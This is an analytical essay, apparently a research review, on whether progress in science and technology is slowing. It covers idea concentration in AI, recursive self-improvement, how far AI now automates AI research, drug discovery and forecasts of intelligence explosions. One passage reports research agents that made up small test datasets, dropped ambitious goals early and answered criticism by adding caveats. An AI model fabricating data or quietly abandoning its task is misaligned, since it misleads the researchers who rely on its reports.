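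Lu and colleagues first measured how concentrated researchers' attention was. They used a program to pick the ten most distinctive keywords in each paper's abstract, then calculated the Gini coefficient of the keywords for each year. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. It was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Over the same period, AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%.

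Researchers switched between AI, computer systems and theory 918,862 times, and 54% of those switches were into AI. That is only slightly more than the 50% expected if every switch were into or out of AI and the two flows were equal.

Lu and colleagues used nouns to track ideas. They counted a noun as an active idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and stopped counting it after three years below that standard, although it could be counted again later. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the deep-learning boom, and again after the Transformer, but declined after each jump.

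They divided the record into three periods (before 2012, 2012 to 2017, and after 2017) and fitted a logistic curve to the number of live ideas in each:

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the number of ideas inherited from the previous period, K is the maximum number of new ideas, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the year when growth is fastest. The ceiling is n₀ + K. After saturation year t_d, the model multiplies the curve by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), so the number of ideas can fall below the ceiling at rate r_d.

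Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of ideas but was followed by a steeper decline, which was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues think a decline is already beginning in research on large language models, before the number of ideas has reached its new ceiling. If the pattern continued, there would be further waves, each with a higher ceiling than the last and each running out of ideas sooner.

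They found a similar cycle in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. New ideas rose with cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules in near-atomic detail, and were already declining when the method won wide recognition in 2015. University laboratories developed the microscopy, so industry money doesn't seem necessary for the cycle. New ideas rose again from late 2018 with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, but this peak was much smaller, and AlphaFold mainly revived old ideas. New ideas began rising again in 2024, for reasons nobody has established.

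Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. Counting them would miss a new idea named with an existing word, such as "attention", which was a common word before it became the name of a central technique in AI. It would also count a fashionable new name for an old method as a new idea. A field can also use a narrower vocabulary because it has found a method that works on many problems. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such concentration can be efficient, but argue that it leaves too little variety for a successor to emerge.

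The evidence from curve fitting is weaker still. The full model has six adjustable numbers and the middle period contains only six years, so the curve can fit closely even if the theory behind it is wrong. The data since 2022 are thinner, and Lu and colleagues say they don't support a definite conclusion about language models. The final year is especially unreliable, since a noun needs a following year of data before it can count as live. The rise in concentration is much better supported than the claim that stronger breakthroughs burn out faster.

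Lu and colleagues also suggest that reforms could make the narrowing worse. Several AI conferences now ask people who submit more papers to review more papers. In a simulation of 100 scientists, five of them very prolific, this rule made accepted papers cluster around the prolific scientists' tastes. They assumed that reviewers care much more about taste than quality, so the simulation shows only that the effect is possible. Still, if crowding is part of the problem, funders and journals could reduce it, whereas they could not fix the problem if good ideas had run out.

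### Diminishing returns and self-improving AI

Thorstad uses falling research productivity to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. In one model by Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that even a small rise in difficulty with each improvement compounds over many rounds, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect machines to avoid this. He doesn't claim that the growth in Bostrom's model is physically impossible.

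Thorstad also objects to arguments from early successes. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design, as when Alan Turing helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, and is weak evidence about the thousandth improvement.

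The natural reply is that AI also multiplies research effort. Diminishing returns slow progress only if effort fails to keep up. Under Moore's law, chips kept improving on schedule for four decades while research productivity fell 18-fold, because effort rose just as fast. AI that improves AI adds to research effort with every round.

Each doubling of transistor density requires only about 14% more research effort than the last. If each doubling also doubled the amount of research that AI running on the chips could do, effort would grow much faster than difficulty, and progress would accelerate. In the whole economy, however, sustaining the same growth rate after technology doubles takes about nine times as much research effort, so if effort only doubled, the growth rate would fall by more than three-quarters.

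Even for chips, the answer depends on whether twice the computing power does twice as much research. The survey that Thorstad cites suggests that it might not. If each doubling instead adds the same amount of effort, equal to 70% of the original research workforce, progress speeds up for about six doublings and peaks at a little over twice its original rate. It returns to its original rate after about 20 doublings, when chips are a million times better, and keeps slowing after that. A period of rapid acceleration and a million-fold improvement are therefore both compatible with Thorstad's argument, as long as neither has to happen in 18 months.

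## What AI and biotechnology have done for research so far

AI's contribution to research can now be roughly measured, though most of the figures come from the companies that build it. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take an experienced person a few days. By mid-August, AI agents (programs that work through a task on their own) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of OpenAI's human researchers.

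In an October post with the same main title, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks by themselves:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents are far better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Very little of their output was high-level planning.

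OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large effect, but much smaller than one might expect from 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday.

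Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own index in September, with a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and never at AL5. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

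The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

### The trend in AI capabilities

If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, faster than before 2024. The rise did not clearly speed up again in 2026, even though agents took over a lot of research work in that period. The extra help may have only offset the growing difficulty of research, as extra researchers did for Moore's law, and it may also take time to show up in finished models.

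The index has no maximum score, so a steady rise doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. Individual tests do have a maximum, but reaching it reveals little about whether AI systems can improve further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which AI systems rerun the code behind published papers and try to reproduce the results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

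The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, because the curves have not flattened so far. This is weak evidence, because the early part of an S-curve gives little sign of where it will level off. The measurements can still show how fast AI is improving and which steps hold it back.

Even the evidence on speed has gaps. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that capability tests may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that the existing evidence is insufficient to forecast where automated research is heading, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

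### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how much AI would have to help AI research for progress to speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. Their feedback loop has three links:

1. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that training a model of a given ability takes less computing.
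2. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

Progress accelerates if the product of the three links' strengths is greater than 1. For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a strength of 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. (In the whole economy, with φ at −2 and λ at 1, the equivalent strength is a third.) For the second link, they use Epoch AI's data, in which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.

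Almost no data exist on the third link, so its required strength is calculated instead. Each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The ECI had risen 16 points since February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

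At 9%, the feedback still adds a lot before it fades. Suppose a company permanently doubles its research effort. Algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles, and the resulting AI raises research productivity by 48%. That raises efficiency by another 48%, the next round adds 25%, and the one after that adds 13%. Efficiency ends up at about five times its starting level, compared with twice without the feedback.

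The 9% average is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) criticised a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. However, the average may understate the current figure, since newer models probably add more per point than older ones.

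The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort still triples, the first link is about twice as strong and the threshold falls to around 7%, so even their 9% would be enough for acceleration. Whether the model implies acceleration therefore depends on which published estimate of algorithmic progress it uses.

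An acceleration could also be brief. If AI improves some parts of model training and not others, the neglected parts limit overall progress, which stalls after what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Some parts also have little room for improvement, and the limit is known. For instance, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. The stall would last until AI learned to improve the neglected parts or companies built more computing power.

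The acceleration might also be narrow. AI might improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and much more slowly at work that is harder to judge.

### Open-ended research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on harder-to-judge work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI use, along with computing for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

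The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the researchers' own, but discarded them after testing them on small datasets, some of which they had made up. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

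Cunningham and colleagues also report a result that seems to conflict with this. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions, and its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But a project involves many decisions. If an agent makes the right choice 95% of the time and a project needs 50 right choices, it gets them all right only about 8% of the time. People also make mistakes, so a good researcher has to notice a dead end and go back, which the agents in Kirgis's experiment were bad at.

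Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't specific to one model. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. If AI's judgement improves as quickly as its engineering did, this bottleneck could disappear within a few years.

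### From code to finished software

In software development, AI has sped up the early steps more than the late ones. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year.

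| Stage of work | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software, because people still had to review the code, test it and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy, mostly from older studies of machines and labour, so it supports their argument about weak links. But the estimate comes from a single industry, and Demirer and colleagues caution that their numbers may not apply elsewhere.

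More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The additional apps may have been poor, or customers may take time to find good ones.

The 30% figure leaves out the effect of the newest tools and any company software that never reaches the public. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the economists didn't estimate how agents that work without a developer watching affect releases, because those agents can't release software themselves. Still, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the same bottleneck at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint.

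### Mathematics without laboratories

Mathematics has fewer bottlenecks of this kind, because a proof needs no laboratory or customers. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have not had time to examine most of the collection.

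A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem follows from its assumptions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and decide whether the theorem matters. If a mathematician needed a week to understand each manuscript, one person would take about 14 years to get through them all. AI could help with this work too. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of progress for the same reason that the number of lines of code is.

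Even so, mathematics can show how quickly research moves when nobody has to wait for an experiment.

### Eroom's law

Biologists do have to wait for experiments, and for decades their results became steadily more expensive. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is roughly an 80-fold fall in 60 years. They called it Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. (The 20-year halving time reported earlier is longer partly because Bloom and colleagues divided spending by researchers' wages, which rose faster than prices, and partly because they started later.)

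Scannell and colleagues blamed several things besides a shortage of ideas. New drugs have to compete with good older ones, many of which are now cheap. Regulators became more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies hired too many people and relied too much on automated screening of huge numbers of molecules.

*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending stopped falling around 2010 and then rose somewhat. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024, although spending also rose a great deal. A long decline in research productivity can therefore end, which counts against the idea that each gain must cost more than the last.

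But most of the decline described by Eroom's law remains. Productivity would have to double about six times to return to its 1950 level, and the consultancy Deloitte put the average cost of developing a drug at large companies at about $2.2 billion in 2024. AI also can't explain much of the recovery, which began around 2010, before deep learning took off. Ringel and colleagues emphasise better information about which biological targets matter, much of it from genetics. Companies also moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where trials can be smaller. These figures count a drug for 5,000 people the same as one for 50 million, so health per dollar may have recovered less than drugs per dollar.

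### Drugs designed with AI

Trial results for drugs that AI helped to find are mixed. The most encouraging are for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug's biological target and its molecule. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and its main purpose was to test safety.

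Takeda reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. Its designers relied heavily on physical simulation of molecules as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. The company Recursion used AI to identify an existing molecule as a possible treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, but dropped it in May 2025 when early signs of benefit did not last.

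Individual cases can't establish a success rate, and even the best early count covers few drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. In the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 passed, which is about normal.

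This pattern makes sense because AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates, but a well-designed molecule still fails if its target has little to do with the disease. If drugs passed the later stages at the usual rates, the first-stage result would raise the share that reach patients by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.2. The number of drugs per dollar would rise by less, because first-stage trials are cheap and the additional drugs that pass them go on to expensive ones. Even doubling it would reverse only one of the six halvings since 1950.

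### What AlphaFold sped up

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is the clearest case of AI removing a bottleneck in biology. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years, and biologists had collected roughly 200,000 in half a century. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Researchers have used them to help work out large structures, such as the pore through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus.

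Experiments are still necessary, and AlphaFold may have led to more of them. Google DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab in which researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. Productive laboratories may have been quicker to adopt it, so some of that gap could have existed anyway. If the effect is real, AlphaFold has helped laboratory research, because its predictions make blurry experimental data easier to interpret.

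Drug development as a whole has changed much less. A protein's shape can help researchers find a way to block it, but not predict whether blocking it will help a patient. If a drug takes 12 years to develop, and finding the target's shape used to take six months of that, predicting the shape instantly saves about 4% of the time. The larger benefit would come from drugs for targets that nobody would otherwise have attempted, but those drugs would take another decade to be approved.

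### Amodei's century in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects future AI systems to have a much larger effect. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in the next 50 to 100. The likely results he lists include preventing nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

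Amodei's timeline starts only when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies. Current evidence about drugs and proteins therefore can't refute his timeline, but it does show which steps would have to speed up.

He acknowledges several limits. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments take time. Good data are sometimes missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and people's habits slow progress. Some things are also physically impossible. But he argues that a few powerful methods, such as gene editing, produce most progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could have found many of them decades earlier. For example, bacteria's gene-cutting system was known for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general tool.

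Clinical trials are the hardest part of medical research to speed up. A new treatment typically takes about ten years to go from the laboratory to approval, so a century allows ten generations of treatments, each building on the results of the last. Fitting ten generations into a decade would require each one to take a year. Covid vaccines show that this is possible, since they went from a published virus genome to emergency use in about 11 months. But their trials produced clear results within months because the disease was spreading fast and the vaccines worked very well.

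Amodei replies that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. He is partly right, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many. But the waiting time doesn't shrink in the same way. To show directly that a treatment lets people live to 150, doctors would have to wait decades, however well it worked. AI could shorten the wait by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts long life, but proving that it does would itself take long studies.

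### The ceiling in medicine

Medicine differs from most technology because one of its main goals, preventing deaths, has a known limit. A death rate can't fall below zero, so once a treatment saves everyone with a disease, a better one can't save more lives.

An adult's risk of dying in the next year doubles with about every eight years of age. If doctors halved that risk at every age, an 80-year-old would have the risk that a 72-year-old has now, and life expectancy would rise by about eight years. Halving the risk again would add about another eight years but prevent fewer deaths, because fewer would remain to prevent. Life expectancy can therefore rise steadily for as long as people can keep halving the risk, even as the reduction in death rates approaches its limit.

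Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, studied life expectancy in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived people. In nearly all of them, it rose more slowly after 1990 than before. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless someone finds a way to slow ageing itself.

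*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) also forecasts slower gains, in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each later year of birth. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the study forecasts a rise of two and a half to three and a half months. More than half of the slowdown comes from the youngest ages, where so few children still die that little improvement is possible.

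This is fairly good evidence that curing diseases one at a time is approaching a plateau in rich countries. It doesn't apply to treatments for ageing, which hardly exist. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice, but no trial has shown that any drug makes people live longer by slowing their ageing. If a drug did this, medicine could have another very large wave of progress. After that, accidents and violence would cause most of the remaining deaths, and medicine would have far less to do. Technological progress as a whole could still continue, because people want more from technology than health.

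### Organisms and materials

Engineered organisms and new materials have no obvious limit on what they can achieve, whereas medicine can't reduce the death rate below zero. A microbe might make fuel, clean up a poison or build a structure, and solving one of these problems still leaves the others to solve. If there are further waves of technological progress, these organisms and materials are therefore the part of biotechnology most likely to support them.

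AI has already designed complete, working genomes, though very small ones. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., 2025) describes using AI to write new versions of a virus that infects bacteria. Of about 300 designs tested, 16 produced working viruses. That 5% success rate is impressive because a random sequence would almost certainly not produce a working virus. Designing a bacterium from scratch is still much harder, since the natural virus has only 5,386 letters in its genome and a common gut bacterium has over four million.

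In materials science, AI has proposed new compounds faster than researchers have tested them. Google DeepMind's GNoME system (2023) predicted 2.2 million new crystals and classified about 380,000 of them as stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials. The lack of an obvious limit also doesn't prove that there is none. Strength, heat resistance and the speed of a chemical reaction all have physical limits, and people might run out of important uses long before they run out of possible organisms.

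### Enhanced researchers

Biotechnology could also lead to later progress by improving researchers themselves, but there is little evidence so far that it can do this to a useful degree.

Drugs are the quickest option to test. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy volunteers stimulants that people take to help them study, then asked them to solve puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a bag. The volunteers worked harder on the drugs, but the quality of their effort fell and they did no better overall. Some drugs help people who are tired or have attention disorders, but that would not start a new wave of invention.

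Choosing embryos by their genes could have a lasting effect. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, using the genetic predictors available then. If every parent did this, about 70% more people would have an IQ above 145, assuming the usual bell curve.

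A 70% increase in exceptional people is no larger, in percentage terms, than 18 years of 3% annual growth in research effort. Better predictors, or editing many genes at once, could produce larger gains. Nobody has shown that such editing would be safe, and a gene that raises test scores might do harm elsewhere in the body. Any gain would come only after the children grew up.

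## What experts and forecasters expect

Most surveys about advanced AI cover when machines will match people, and very few cover what happens to invention afterwards. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), for example, collected expert forecasts for five scenarios of transformative AI and by design drew no conclusions about their economic effects. The main exception is a survey of people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016.

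### The two-year and thirty-year question

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew replies from 2,778 researchers, 15% of the roughly 18,500 who received the invitation. Some were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. The term means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These respondents estimated the chance that such machines would make technology worldwide improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. The median of the 298 answers was 20% within two years of the machines' arrival and 80% within thirty.

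A tenfold increase would mean a century's progress in a decade. At least half of these researchers thought an increase of that size very likely within thirty years of such machines. The question doesn't cover what happens afterward, so someone who expects ten years of rapid progress and then a permanent plateau could answer 80%, as could someone who expects the new pace to last for centuries.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the medians in the 2016 round were also 20% and 80%. Answers to a related question hardly changed either. For that question, AI Impacts described the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

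| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% of respondents | 9% of respondents |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

Using the midpoint of each band gives an average of about 43% in 2016 and 44% in 2023. Over the same seven years, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2061 to 2047. Their views about when AI would arrive therefore changed much more than their views about its consequences. It may be reasonable that the latter barely changed, since nobody has observed a world with such machines. Or people may just write 20% when they think "probably not at once" and 80% when they think "probably in the end".

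In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the researchers' answers don't make sense. He argues that if machines can do everything better than people, a tenfold acceleration obviously follows. He also finds it absurd that researchers gave only a 10% chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of high-level machine intelligence (the median for thirty years was 60%).

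His second complaint is the stronger one, because machines that beat every worker on both quality and price are already most of the way there. A tenfold speed-up in technology as a whole is harder to achieve in two years, because clinical trials and power stations would still take time to finish, and because AI Impacts asked respondents when such machines would be feasible, even if nobody was using them.

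The hesitation about the first two years also predates these surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), based on a survey from 2012 and 2013, found that experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI.

### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The response rate was 10%, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts drew its sample.

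In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published new timelines from its panel of AI experts and from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. By July, about 1,900 people had answered a question about the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts.

| Forecasters | What has to exist | Median date |
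|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | machines that could do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | the same | 2047 |
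| Metaculus | a general AI that can also, for example, assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |

The date in the second row is 56 years later than the date in the first, which is a reason for caution about relying on these numbers. It should be no later, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap, although different definitions and wording probably account for part of it.

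The institute's dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median panellist gave this an 80% chance, and the median date if it happens is 2050. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050, although the two medians may come from different panellists.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". Taken literally, that is the kind of technology that arrives about once every hundred years. AI would then be one of a series that includes electricity, and more could follow. But the experts were rating AI's effect by 2040, and some who chose this answer may have expected the effect to grow much larger later.

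### What economists expect

In a survey led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve, 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public considered three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Klement summarises their answers in *How fast is AI going to develop?*. Every group expected almost no extra economic growth if AI progressed slowly. They expected moderate progress to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Even with rapid progress towards something like AGI, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year.

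Klement suspects the industry specialists of talking up their own business. That is plausible, but they may also know more about what the next models can do. The survey is more useful than most because it separates how fast AI improves from how much that affects the economy. Even economists who assumed the rapid scenario didn't predict anything close to explosive growth.

Individual forecasts vary much more widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several, including estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the bank Goldman Sachs. It also includes a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Quality through Technical Change* (2024) cites a forecast by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that assumes AGI.

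| Forecast | Output after ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 1% higher than without AI |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% higher than without AI |
| Korinek and Suh | twice its starting level |
| Aschenbrenner, if growth stayed at 30% | nearly 14 times its starting level |

These forecasts differ enormously on the first decade and do not cover the second. Aschenbrenner's 30% could be the start of a long acceleration, or a rush of factory building that ends when the easy sites run out.

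Projections that look further ahead mostly show growth falling. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites a review of long-range projections of income per person, which concluded that growth would probably keep declining in most countries. He acknowledges that the majority view isn't decisive. It is even weaker evidence about AI, because such projections usually extend existing trends in population and productivity, and so leave out any change AI might make to those trends.

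### Views on the years after AI

Economists who expect a return to ordinary growth can point to a long record of it. Conversable Economist notes that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and that electric light, antibiotics and the internet did not change this long-run rate. If AI only sustains that rate, as Charles Jones thinks possible, it is one of many such technologies, and later ones would be needed to keep growth from fading. The same blog adds that better health could matter more than growth, in which case output figures would miss much of what AI achieved.

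Robin Hanson, who forecasts an economy that doubles every few weeks, is the best-known economist on the other side. Vinding quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who called this forecast "the single craziest claim" in Hanson's book on the subject. At least one of Vinding's reasons for doubt is now out of date. He wrote that the rapid growth in the computing used for the largest AI training runs didn't appear to have continued after 2018, but companies went on to train far larger models.

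Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that an intelligence explosion, a burst of AI progress that packs years of advances into months or less, is a real possibility. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, but they call the evidence preliminary and stress how uncertain the outcome is. Pachocki works at OpenAI and Clark at Anthropic, so both have access to unpublished evidence and a commercial interest in AI. But the group also asks governments to find ways of constraining an explosion, so the paper seems unlikely to be meant as promotion.

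An explosion in this sense is a change of speed, and any of the three outcomes could follow it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers. Most expected AI to progress from assistant to autonomous developer of AI, but their predictions diverged about what would happen after that.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow much sooner, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread about his essays on AI and computing. He has argued that much recent improvement came from using far more computing for training and for each answer, and that companies can't keep multiplying the amount they use. If he is right, transformative AI will take longer to arrive. His forecast covers AI over the next few years, not technological progress after a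 transition.

Other forecasters moved in the opposite direction in November 2026, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The researchers concluded that AI development there was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, responded that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

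In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline forecast.

### People who thought progress was nearly over

Claims that discovery is almost complete have a poor reputation. The most famous came from the physicist Albert Michelson, who said at the opening of a Chicago laboratory in 1894 that "it seems probable that most of the grand underlying principles have been firmly established". Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year, and radioactivity, the electron, quantum theory and relativity followed within about a decade.

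Michelson was less foolish than popular versions of the story make him sound. He began by warning that it is never safe to rule out further marvels, and he attributed the remark that future truths lie "in the sixth place of decimals" to an unnamed eminent physicist. People often credit Lord Kelvin with saying that there was nothing new to discover in physics, but nobody has found a reliable source for the quotation.

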